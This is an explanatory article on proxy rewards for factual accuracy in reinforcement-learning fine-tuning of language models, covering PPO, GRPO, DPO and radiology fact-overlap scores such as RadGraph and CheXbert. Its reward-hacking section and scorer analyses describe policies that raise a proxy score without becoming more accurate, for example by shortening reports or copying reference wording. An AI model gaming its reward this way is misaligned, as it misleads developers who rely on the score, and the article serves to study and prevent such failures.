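# Proxy rewards for factual accuracy in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models, and how they are exploited

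## What a proxy reward for factual accuracy is

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining fits it to a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning fits it to examples of the task. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes texts, a program scores them, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The model is called the *policy* in this last stage.

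No program can directly measure the factual accuracy of free text, so developers who want a model to state facts correctly train it with a *proxy reward*, a number that a computer can calculate and that tends to rise with accuracy. For a chest X-ray report, the proxy may be the share of findings that also appear in a radiologist's report on the same image. General questions usually have no reference answer, so the proxy may be the share of claims in the model's answer that web search results support.

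### What next-word training leaves out

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise the same kind of loss. For an input $x$ and a human-written text with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ it is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

which is small when the model gives each token a high probability after the tokens before it. Accuracy enters only through the wording. Suppose a radiologist wrote "no effusion" and the model puts most of its probability on "small" where the report has "no". That is a medical error. If the model instead puts most of its probability on "normal" where the report has "unremarkable", it has picked a synonym. The loss is the same in both cases as long as the radiologist's own word got the same probability. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*,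 call next-token prediction "agnostic to the clinical utility" of a report for this reason.

A model that fits human text well also learns human errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

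In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a model that closely fits an error-free text distribution will still produce falsehoods. Its error rate will be at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse valid and invalid statements. Their standard example is birthdays, because no pattern links a person to a date. The model learns that a date belongs in the sentence but has little basis for choosing the right one. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always answers "I don't know" escapes the bound, but it fits the text badly. Later training could therefore lower the error rate by moving the model away from a close fit. This will rarely teach the model the missing birthdays, but it can make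 the model less likely to guess them.

Unlike next-word training, reinforcement learning scores whole texts that the policy itself wrote. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, point out that in next-word training the model always continues a human's words, while in use it continues its own. Early mistakes then accumulate, because the model never had to continue its own text in training.

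### One training step

A policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ generates several reports for a single X-ray $x$. The reports differ because the policy samples them at random. The scorer compares each one with the radiologist's report and returns a number. For example, four reports might get 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9.

The next operation subtracts a *baseline* $b$ from each score, and the result is the *advantage* of that report. With the average of the four scores, 0.5, as the baseline, the advantages are −0.3, −0.1, 0 and +0.4. The optimiser then moves the weights in the direction

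$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

which raises the probability of texts with a positive advantage and lowers that of texts with a negative one. The reward $r(y)$ appears only as a multiplier. Nothing has to differentiate it, so the scorer can be a parser, a search engine or another language model.

Rennie and colleagues show that the baseline does not change the expected direction of the step, provided that it does not depend on the text being scored. The probabilities of all texts sum to one whatever the weights are, so the term with $b$ averages out to zero. An average that includes the text's own score slightly breaks this condition, but this only shrinks the expected step by a constant factor. The baseline reduces noise. Without it, the report that scored 0.2 would gain probability too, and only the average over very many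 samples would distinguish good reports from bad ones.

Because the advantage is relative, an error that all four reports share lowers their scores by about the same amount and cancels out of the comparison. When every report gets the same score, every advantage is zero. According to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), only the penalty described next then changes the weights.

That penalty keeps the policy near the *starting model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The full objective is

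$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It holds the policy to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. They also restate the known solution of this problem: the best policy gives each text a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Consider two texts that the starting model finds equally likely and whose rewards differ by 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy makes the better-scoring one about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and at $\beta = 0.01$ about 22,000 times. Real training runs stop well short of this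 optimum, and many rescale the reward, but with a small $\beta$ even slight differences in score can swamp the starting model's probabilities.

A run repeats this step many times. Gundersen and colleagues sampled eight reports for each of 512 images per step, over 300 steps, which makes about 1.2 million scored reports. No human could rate that many texts, so a program has to score them.

### The algorithms

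Rennie and colleagues used *self-critical sequence training* to train image captioning models. Its baseline is the score of the caption the model produces by choosing the most probable word at every position. Training makes a sampled caption more probable only if it scores higher than this baseline. They rewarded CIDEr, a measure of word overlap with human captions, which rose from 90.9 with next-word training to 106.3 (17%). METEOR, an overlap measure they did not reward, rose from 24.1 to 25.5 (6%). *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) reported better results from a different baseline without extra computation.

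*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). PPO takes several optimisation steps on each batch of samples, which is risky because the samples become outdated as the policy changes. It therefore clips the ratio between the new and old probability of each action (for a language model, each token), typically to within 20% of 1, so that moving further in the rewarded direction brings no further gain. On seven simulated robot tasks, the average normalised score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Clipping limits how far one update departs from the previous policy, while the KL penalty limits total drift from the starting model. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value function, which learns to predict the reward.

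*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), replaces the value function with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt, as in the worked example above. This saves the memory that another large network would need, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also lists as an advantage. The group size was 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments, 8 for Gundersen and colleagues, and 4 for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), who trained a model to give long factual answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group, which turns −0.3, −0.1, 0 and +0.4 into roughly −1.2, −0.4, 0 and +1.6. Advantages a tenth as large would give the same result, so if tiny differences between scores are noise in the scorer, the division makes them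 as large as real differences. Chen and colleagues use a modified version without this division.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, works offline. It needs a fixed collection of pairs, each with a chosen text $y_c$ and a rejected text $y_r$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

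where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the chosen text gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the yardstick. No sampling or scoring takes place during training. A proxy can still do the choosing beforehand: Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and, among pairs of similar length, took the one with the widest gap in the share of supported claims. A flaw in the score then reaches the policy through the pairs, although the policy gets no fresh scores for whatever new kinds of text it starts to write.

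### Truth, agreement, support and preference

Each of these methods increases whatever number it is given, so the result depends on what that number measures. Four properties of a statement are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whether it agrees with a *reference text*, whether retrieved evidence such as a web page supports it, and whether a human or machine judge prefers the text that contains it. A reference text is a human-written text for the same input that the scorer treats as correct.

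Suppose a model is asked when a town's bridge opened, and the correct answer is 1932. The reference answer is 1931, because its writer took the year from the foundation stone. The search engine returns a page that misprints the year as 1933. The judge doesn't have the correct date and gives higher scores to full, confident replies.

| Answer | True | Agrees with the reference | Evidence supports it | Judge prefers it |
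|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In 1932." | yes | no | no | no |
| "In 1931." | no | yes | no | no |
| "In 1933." | no | no | yes | no |
| "On 14 May 1934, before a large crowd." | no | no | no | yes |

Training would move the policy towards a different row for each reward. The example is contrived. Most references and web pages have such dates right, which is why agreement and support work as proxies at all.

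But these gaps do occur in practice. A radiologist looking for pneumonia may leave an old rib fracture out of the report, and a model that mentions the fracture then makes a true statement that matches nothing in the report. Reports also compare the image with earlier ones ("the effusion has decreased"), and a model given a single image can match such a sentence only by guessing. Gundersen and colleagues evaluated on reports with such comparisons removed.

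Preference is probably the loosest of the stand-ins. Human annotators often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and models trained on their judgements inherit the bias. A survey passage in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer responses that agree with them. A language model in the role of judge does not escape the difficulty: Chen and colleagues reject it as the measure of factuality in long answers because the judge is itself prone to hallucination. (Learned reward models, which imitate such judgements, are the main rival to scores that count facts.)

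### Precision, recall and F1

Scores that count facts mostly take one of three forms. Say a reference report contains eight facts, and the model's report states five, of which four match. *Precision* is the share of stated facts that match, 4/5 = 0.8. *Recall* is the share of reference facts that the model's report states, 4/8 = 0.5. *F1* is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx 0.62.$$

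The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A report with only two facts, both matching, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. Its ordinary average is 0.63, almost the same as the first report's 0.65, but its F1 is only 0.4.

Recall requires a list of the facts that a text should contain. An open question comes with no such list, so Chen and colleagues report precision together with the number of supported claims, the *detail level*. All of these measures depend on checking claims against a reference, so a false statement counts as a match if the reference also contains it.

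### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the failure that a proxy invites. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the average reward of a policy under the proxy and under the quality that is really wanted. The pair is *hackable* if two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exist with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

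Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans only the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, although the second robot does twice as much good. A factual score that counts some kinds of finding but not others has the same structure.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all possible policies, the only unhackable pairs of reward functions are those in which one is constant or both rank all policies the same way. No practical score for factual accuracy will meet that standard. But the definition concerns what could happen under some change of policy, so we can infer little from it about what a given training run will do.

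Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition closer to practice. For them a proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which in language model training is the starting model. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The correlation holds for the texts that the starting model tends to write, and training moves the policy towards texts that were rare or absent among them. This also explains the use of a penalty for moving away. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the true improvement, and that a stronger correlation permits a weaker penalty. (Their theory favours a different measure of distance, the $\chi^2$ divergence, over the usual KL.)

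*Reward hacking* is commonly used more broadly than in either definition. It means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not improve, or that damage, what the proxy is meant to measure, even if the policy as a whole is still better than its starting model. This broader sense suits factual scores better, since a model can become more accurate while part of the increase in its score comes from changes that do not improve accuracy.

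Gundersen and colleagues trained the same X-ray model on several rewards and checked the results with GREEN, a measure that none of the runs used as a reward. GREEN uses a language model to count matched findings and clinically significant errors. When the reward was RadGraph-F1, an F1 score over entities and relations extracted from the generated and reference reports, RadGraph-F1 rose from 19.0 to 20.1, but GREEN fell from 29.1 to 23.5 and the average report shrank from 207 characters to 93. When the reward was a composite that included a RadGraph score among other measures, GREEN rose to 32.7. GREEN is itself a proxy, so these results don't establish how accurate the reports were. But both runs improved the measure they optimised, while GREEN improved in only one of them. A rising reward is therefore not enough to show that reports are becoming more accurate, and using any such score depends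 on knowing when a higher score means a more accurate text.

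## Turning a reference text into facts that can be scored

To build a fact-overlap reward, a developer chooses a kind of fact to count, an extractor that finds such facts in a text, and a rule for when two facts match. Write $F(y)$ for the set of facts that the extractor finds in a generated text $y$, and $F(y^*)$ for the set it finds in the reference text $y^*$. The reward is then usually the F1 score of the two sets,

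$$r(y) = \frac{2\,|F(y)\cap F(y^*)|}{|F(y)|+|F(y^*)|},$$

which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall in a shorter form. Nothing in the formula refers to the X-ray or to the patient. The scorer compares two texts, and whatever $F$ drops from them has no effect on the reward.

The main decision is how detailed each fact should be. A label such as "pleural effusion: present" (fluid around the lung) is easy to extract and match, but it leaves out the size of the effusion and the side of the chest. A more detailed fact can include both, but the extractor will get it wrong more often, and two texts that agree on most of the details may still fail to match.

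### The RadGraph scheme

*RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) introduced the scheme behind the RadGraph-F1 score that Gundersen and colleagues optimised. The scheme turns a chest X-ray report into a graph whose nodes are *entities*, each made up of one or more adjacent words. An entity is either Anatomy, a body part such as "lung", or an Observation, such as "effusion" or "increased". Every Observation is also labelled definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. In "no pneumothorax" (no air around the lung), the word "no" is not an entity, but because of it "pneumothorax" is labelled definitely absent.

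Three kinds of arrow connect the entities:

- *Modify* runs from a qualifying word to the word it qualifies, as from "small" to "effusion".
- *Located At* runs from an Observation to a body part, as from "effusion" to "pleural".
- *Suggestive Of* runs from one Observation to another that the radiologist infers from it, as from "opacity" to "infection".

An earlier scheme had separate entity types for modifiers. Jain and colleagues dropped them, partly to make annotation easier, so "small" and "effusion" are both Observations. A score that counts entities therefore gives the two words the same weight.

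Three radiologists annotated 500 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital, and marked about 29 entities and 22 relations per report. In the training set, 43% of the entities were body parts, and the rest were observations marked present (41%), absent (11%) or uncertain (5%). Jain and colleagues then trained a language model, the extractor, on these annotations to produce the graph automatically. It covers only the sections of a report that interpret the image, and leaves out the patient's history.

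### Three rewards from one graph

Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, derive three rewards from these graphs. Let $v_i$ be an entity, $\ell_i$ its type and label, $E$ the set of relations and $\ell_{ij}$ the type of the relation from $v_i$ to $v_j$. Each reward is the F1 score between two sets, one for the generated report and one for the reference. The rewards differ only in what goes into the sets:

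$$\mathrm{RG_E}:\ \{(v_i, \ell_i)\}$$

$$\mathrm{RG_{ER}}:\ \{(v_i, \ell_i, \epsilon_i)\},\quad \epsilon_i = 1 \text{ if } v_i \text{ has a relation in } E,\ \text{else } 0$$

$$\mathrm{RG_{\overline{ER}}}:\ \{(v_i, \ell_i, v_j, \ell_{ij}) : (v_i,v_j)\in E\}\ \cup\ \{(v_i,\ell_i) : v_i \text{ has no relation}\}$$

Delbrouck and colleagues write out the sets for a report of an increased opacity in the right lower lobe that suggests infection. In these sets, an entity counts as having a relation only if an arrow starts at it, so "opacity" gets $\epsilon = 1$, while "lobe" and "infection" get 0 because arrows only end there. The opacity contributes the pair (opacity, present) for RG_E, and two facts for the variant that requires relations to match, (opacity, present, infection, suggestive of) and (opacity, present, lobe, located at).

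Labeling the reference "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." by hand gives five entity-label pairs: (small, present), (left, anatomy), (pleural, anatomy), (effusion, present) and (pneumothorax, absent). The report "Left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." has four pairs, all of which match, so its precision is 1, its recall is 4/5 and its F1 is 0.89. The report "No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." has three pairs. Two of them match, which gives an F1 of 0.50 even though the effusion, the only abnormality in the reference, is marked absent. If the score compared words and ignored labels, all three would match and the F1 would be 0.75.

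All three RadGraph rewards give the same values here, but they differ when a report contains the right entities in the wrong combination. Suppose the reference reads "Effusion on the right. Opacity on the left." and the model swaps the sides. Both texts have the same four entity-label pairs, and in both, a relation starts at "effusion" and another at "opacity". RG_E and RG_ER therefore give full marks to a report that puts both findings on the wrong side. The third reward also compares which entity each relation points to. Only "right" and "left", which have no outgoing relations, still match, so the score drops to 0.5.

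The strict variant counts a relation only if its type and target both match. Delbrouck and colleagues found that only 20.4% of the relations written by a model trained on this reward met that standard. The figure was 38.7% for a model trained and scored with RG_ER, which requires only that an entity have some relation in both texts. The researchers suspect that the strict rule penalises too many partly correct relations, and the looser reward produced the better model in their experiments.

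All three also merge repeated mentions because they are sets of words. If a report describes an effusion on each side, the pair (effusion, present) counts once under RG_E, and a model that finds only one effusion still gets credit for the pair.

### Entities with a check for contradiction

Before the RadGraph rewards, Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, had proposed fact_ENT, the F1 score over entities without presence labels. A general biomedical extractor finds the entities $E_{\text{gen}}$ and $E_{\text{ref}}$, and

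$$\mathrm{precision} = \frac{1}{|E_{\text{gen}}|}\sum_{e\in E_{\text{gen}}}\delta(e,E_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{recall} = \frac{1}{|E_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{e\in E_{\text{ref}}}\delta(e,E_{\text{gen}}),$$

where $\delta(e,E)$ is 1 if $e$ is in $E$ and 0 otherwise. In their own illustration, a model writes that the left pleural effusion has grown, while the reference says that there is no left effusion. "Pleural" and "effusion" both count as matches.

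To stop such matches, Miura and colleagues add *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For each entity, the scorer takes the sentence that contains it and looks up the most similar sentence in the other report. An NLI model then judges the pair. The resulting reward, fact_ENTNLI, replaces $\delta$ with

$$\phi(e,E) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } e\in E \text{ and the verdict is not contradiction,}\\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is entailment,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

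The second line gives credit even for an entity that does not occur in the other report, as long as that report implies the sentence. This allows for some paraphrase, unlike exact matching.

In the effusion example, "No pleural effusion" contradicts "Small left pleural effusion", so no entity in either sentence gets credit, and only "pneumothorax" counts as a match. With the same five reference entities, precision is 1/3, recall 1/5 and F1 0.25. Delbrouck and colleagues argue that RG_E already covers what fact_ENTNLI does, because it also penalises contradictions, through wrong presence labels. But RG_E penalises this contradiction less, since "pleural" still counts as a match.

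The stronger penalty depends on the NLI model's accuracy. A model trained only on existing medical sentence pairs classified 53.3% of radiology sentence pairs correctly. Miura and colleagues raised this to 77.8% by adding 6,000 training pairs labelled with simple rules. For instance, one rule labelled a pair a contradiction if both sentences concerned the same entities and one negated the other.

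### Disease labels

A much coarser score uses CheXbert, a model that reads a chest X-ray report and assigns a status (positive, negative, uncertain or unspecified) to each of 14 observations. The scorer runs CheXbert on the generated and reference reports and computes F1 over the labels. Miura et al. and Delbrouck et al. score only five of the observations: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. Miura et al. chose these because they are the best represented in real reports, which makes the score less noisy.

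The table shows four of the scores for variations on the effusion report. The entities were found by hand, and the NLI and CheXbert columns show what the scores would be if neither model made mistakes.

| Generated report | Entity words only (fact_ENT) | With labels (RG_E) | With NLI (fact_ENTNLI) | Five CheXbert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1 |
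| "No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| "Small left pleural effusion. Pneumothorax." | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |

CheXbert labels separate the report that misses the effusion most sharply from the others. They also give full marks to a report that puts the effusion on the wrong side, because side is not a label, and to one that invents a pneumothorax, because pneumothorax is not among the five findings scored. The entity scores fall only slightly when the side is wrong. NLI does not help with this error, because a right effusion does not rule out a left one, and the rules that Miura and colleagues used to label training pairs treat such opposites as neutral.

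Real reports show similar disagreement between scores. Miura and colleagues measured how well each score tracked clinical accuracy, as judged by CheXbert labels, on reports from one of their models. The rank correlation was 0.20 for fact_ENT and 0.26 for fact_ENTNLI, compared with 0.09 for BLEU and 0.03 for CIDEr, which measure word overlap. Correlations this low mean that replacing one fact score with another will often change which of two reports gets the higher reward.

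### Captions, summaries, tables and histories

In *SPICE*, Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) apply the same construction to image captions, with human-written captions as the standard. They point out that word-overlap measures rate "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" as similar because both contain "standing on top of a". SPICE parses each caption into a *scene graph* of objects, attributes and relations, converts the graph into tuples, and computes F1 over the tuples. The caption about the girl becomes six tuples: (girl), (court), (girl, young), (girl, standing), (court, tennis) and (girl, on top of, court).

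Two words match in SPICE if they have the same base form or if WordNet, a dictionary of word senses, lists them as synonyms. A tuple with one wrong element gets no partial credit. Anderson and colleagues argue that relations such as "in" and "on" are so common that matching one should earn no credit when the objects are wrong. Each image has several human captions, and the reference is the union of their graphs, so a detail that only one writer mentioned still counts as correct.

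Across the entries to a 2015 captioning competition, SPICE correlated at 0.88 with the share of captions that people rated at least as good as a human's, compared with 0.53 for METEOR and 0.43 for CIDEr. These systems predate SPICE, so none had been trained to raise it. Anderson and colleagues warn that listing objects and attributes without grammar could game the metric.

In 2019, Goodrich and colleagues proposed comparing the relation tuples (subject, relation, object) in a summary with those in the reference. Suppose a summary calls Jean-Claude Juncker the president of the European Parliament, when he was president of the European Commission. If the reference mentions both institutions, every name in the summary matches even though the tuple (Juncker, president of, European Parliament) does not.

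When the task is to describe a table, the input is already a list of facts. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) introduced *PARENT*, a metric that checks a description against the table as well as a human-written reference. The reference often diverges from the table. For example, a biography may state a nationality that the table does not contain and leave out a birthplace that it does. PARENT counts short word sequences, and for precision it accepts a sequence if either the reference or the table supports it. Including a correct birthplace therefore does not lower precision, even if the human writer omitted it.

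The appendix to *ToTTo* (2020) explains that recall in PARENT has two parts, with a parameter $\lambda$ setting their relative weight. The first part compares the text with the reference and the table together. The second gives extra credit for phrases from the table that the reference may lack. In *ToTTo*, a dataset for this task, the extra credit applies only to highlighted parts of the table, so a text can't earn it by reciting irrelevant records.

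A reward can also compare two graphs as wholes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kongzi*, trained a language model for ancient Chinese history. They sampled 3,000 factual statements from historical texts, extracted the people, places, dates and relations in them, and had domain experts verify the result. In training, an extractor builds a graph from the model's output, and the factual part of the reward is

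$$\cos\big(f(\mathcal{G}_{\text{model}}),\, f(\mathcal{G}_{\text{gold}})\big),$$

where $f$ turns a graph into a vector and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The total reward is a weighted sum of this term and others for logical coherence, format and repetition.

Everything here depends on $f$. Suppose $f$ simply used one coordinate per possible fact, set to 1 if the graph contains it. The cosine would then be

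$$\frac{|F(y)\cap F(y^*)|}{\sqrt{|F(y)|\,|F(y^*)|}},$$

the geometric mean of precision and recall. It would give the two effusion reports 0.89 and 0.52, almost the same as F1. Yang and colleagues instead use a dense vector, in which similar graphs are likely to lie close together. That could help with paraphrase, but an answer that assigns a battle to the wrong general might also stay close to the right one. They want reversed relations and missing entities to lower the reward, and the cosine can do this only as far as $f$ separates such graphs. Nor can a developer read off from a cosine which fact was wrong, as one can from a list of unmatched tuples.

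### True facts that the reference lacks

An overlap score counts every fact outside the reference as an error, even a true one such as the old rib fracture. If a model copies the effusion report exactly and correctly adds "Old rib fracture.", its report has eight entity-label pairs, of which five match. The F1 is 0.77, lower than the 0.80 for a report that puts the effusion on the wrong side.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how common such true additions are in news summaries. They checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 summaries that the model BART had written of BBC articles. About two thirds followed from the article. Another 441 (15.5%) did not follow from it but were true, and 421 (14.8%) did not follow from it and were false or impossible to confirm.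 The remaining 2% misused something in the article. In one example of a true addition, the article mentions only "Mr Juncker", and the summary correctly gives his first name and office.

About half of the entities without support in the article were true, and probably slightly more, since annotators labelled an entity non-factual whenever they found nothing about it online. Cao and colleagues also tested a simple rule that flags any entity whose words do not occur in the article. The rule was 93% accurate at judging whether the article supports an entity, but only 81% accurate at judging whether the entity is true. Comparing the probabilities that language models assign to an entity with and without access to the article raised the accuracy for truth to 91%.

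These counts compare summaries with the full article. A reference summary in this dataset is a single sentence, so it would lack many more true facts than the article does. The proportion could be very different for X-ray reports, because a model has no world knowledge about a particular patient's lungs. PARENT avoids part of the problem by checking the input as well as the reference. This works for a table because a program can read its records, but an X-ray has no such records.

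### Errors in the reference

F1 is symmetric, so the effusion example also works in reverse. Suppose the radiologist missed a small left effusion and wrote "No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." A model that reports the effusion correctly gets 0.50, and a model that repeats the mistake gets 1.

*Automated Radiology Report Generation* (Sloan, Clatworthy and colleagues, 2024) cites a discrepancy rate of 3–5% for radiology reports. At that rate the great majority of references are sound, and isolated mistakes should largely average out over a long training run. But if radiologists habitually miss a finding, the reward would consistently favour reports that miss it too.

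### Paraphrase

Miura and colleagues note that "left and right" effusions are the same as "bilateral" effusions. Under RG_E, "Left and right pleural effusions" has four entities and "Bilateral pleural effusions" has three. Two match, for an F1 of 0.57, which is barely higher than the score of the report that denied the effusion. SPICE's synonym lists would not help, because "bilateral" is not a synonym of either "left" or "right". Miura and colleagues combine their rewards with BERTScore, which compares texts by learned representations of their words.

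Disease labels handle paraphrase better than exact entity matching does, because a labeller can assign "cardiomegaly" to a report that says "the heart is enlarged". Exact matching rewards the policy for learning the radiologists' usual wording as well as their findings, so some of any rise in the reward will come from the wording.

### Extractor mistakes

On test reports from the Boston hospital, the RadGraph extractor reached an F1 of 0.94 for entities and 0.82 for relations. On reports from Stanford, which its training data did not include, it reached 0.91 and 0.73. The Boston test reports contain about 26 entities each, so at an F1 of 0.94 the extractor gets roughly one or two wrong per report.

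Some of this comes from the annotation scheme rather than the extractor. Two radiologists who annotated the same Stanford reports agreed on relations with an F1 of only 0.75. In "bands of coarse linear opacity", for example, one marked all three qualifying words as modifying "opacity", while the other linked them in a chain. The scheme permits both readings. A better extractor could therefore do little to make relations on such reports more reliable, which is a reason to be wary of rewards that require exact relations.

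The extractor does worst on uncertain observations, with an F1 of about 0.70 at both hospitals. Radiologists hedge often. Sloan and colleagues cite a finding that 35% of reports express uncertainty. The line between definite and uncertain is also vague. A radiologist annotated "with suggestion of osteopenia" (low bone density) as definitely present, and the extractor labelled it uncertain. If the reference says that edema "cannot be excluded" and the model writes "mild edema", RG_E gives no credit for the edema, even when both texts describe the same faint shadow.

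Since the same extractor processes both texts, some of its mistakes cancel. If it always mislabels "fat pad", two reports that mention a fat pad in the same words will still match. Mistakes matter more when the wording differs, which adds to the advantage of copying the radiologists' phrases. The published accuracy figures are for reports written by radiologists, so they are weak evidence of how well the extractor handles the text a policy drifts towards during training.

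SPICE's parser can make worse errors. *Video Description* (2018) gives the caption "white dog swimming through river", where the parser might take "swimming" for the object and "dog" for its attribute. Almost none of the caption's tuples would then match a reference about a white dog. *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* (2016) shows another caption that the parser misreads, which could affect the score in the same way.

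### Unequal importance

Each unmatched fact lowers the score by about the same amount, whatever it means for the patient. In the table, the invented pneumothorax and the wrong side both get 0.80 under RG_E. An invented pneumothorax might lead a doctor to put a tube into a healthy chest. Leaving out "small" lowers the score about half as much as either error, and is often harmless.

Body parts make up more than 40% of the entities in RadGraph's training data and are not labeled as present or absent, so "pleural" matches whether the report lists an effusion as present or absent.

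Normal findings have a similar effect. Sloan and colleagues note that the few sentences about abnormalities in radiology reports can get lost among many near-identical sentences about normal appearances. Adding "No consolidation. No edema. Heart size is normal." to the reference and to both candidate reports from the effusion example gives each text five more pairs, all of which match. The score for the report that leaves out "small" rises from 0.89 to 0.95. The score for the report that denies the effusion rises from 0.50 to 0.78, although that report still misses the patient's only abnormality.

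## Training a model on the overlap score

Models trained on a fact-overlap reward first undergo supervised training on human-written reports, then reinforcement learning on the score. Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019) developed the method for summaries in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*. Their model condensed the findings section of a chest X-ray report into the short conclusion that follows it. The reward was the share of disease labels on which the model's summary agreed with the radiologist's. Miura and colleagues, and later Delbrouck and colleagues, trained models that write the findings directly from the image.

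### Supervised training first

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen texts that the policy already writes sometimes, so the policy needs to produce passable reports before the score is of much use. Zhang, Malon and colleagues (2025), in *EditGRPO*, tried skipping the supervised stage and training a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters directly on chest X-rays with GRPO. It averaged 0.17 over seven clinical metrics, compared with 0.44 for the same model after supervised training alone. Normal X-rays vastly outnumber abnormal ones, and the policy often wrote a generic statement that there was no finding. When every report in a group contains that statement, all the advantages are zero.

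The supervised stage can also go on too long. Zhang, Malon and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the checkpoint one epoch (one pass through the data) before convergence to prevent collapse. A fully converged model probably writes less varied reports, which leaves fewer differences between them to compare.

Even from that checkpoint, standard GRPO reached only 0.42, slightly worse than longer supervised training. The best version reached 0.47 by adding edited reports to each group. For each X-ray, the policy samples five reports, and a program makes a copy of each and corrects it using the reference. For example, if the model wrote that the heart is normal but the reference describes it as enlarged, the program swaps in the reference sentence. The group then includes corrected reports to compare with the raw ones, even when all the raw ones make the same mistake.

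### The self-critical gradient

Delbrouck and colleagues train on the RadGraph rewards with self-critical sequence training. For an X-ray $x$, the gradient of the loss is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta) \approx -\big(r(Y) - r(\bar Y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(Y \mid x).$$

Here $Y$ is one report sampled from the model, $r(Y)$ is its overlap score, and $r(\bar Y)$ is the baseline. Moving the weights in the direction of the last factor makes $Y$ more probable. The minus sign is there because the optimiser moves against the gradient of a loss.

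Miura and colleagues use the standard self-critical baseline, which is the score of a report the model generates without random sampling, as do Zhang, Merck and colleagues. Delbrouck and colleagues describe their baseline as the expected reward of reports sampled from the model.

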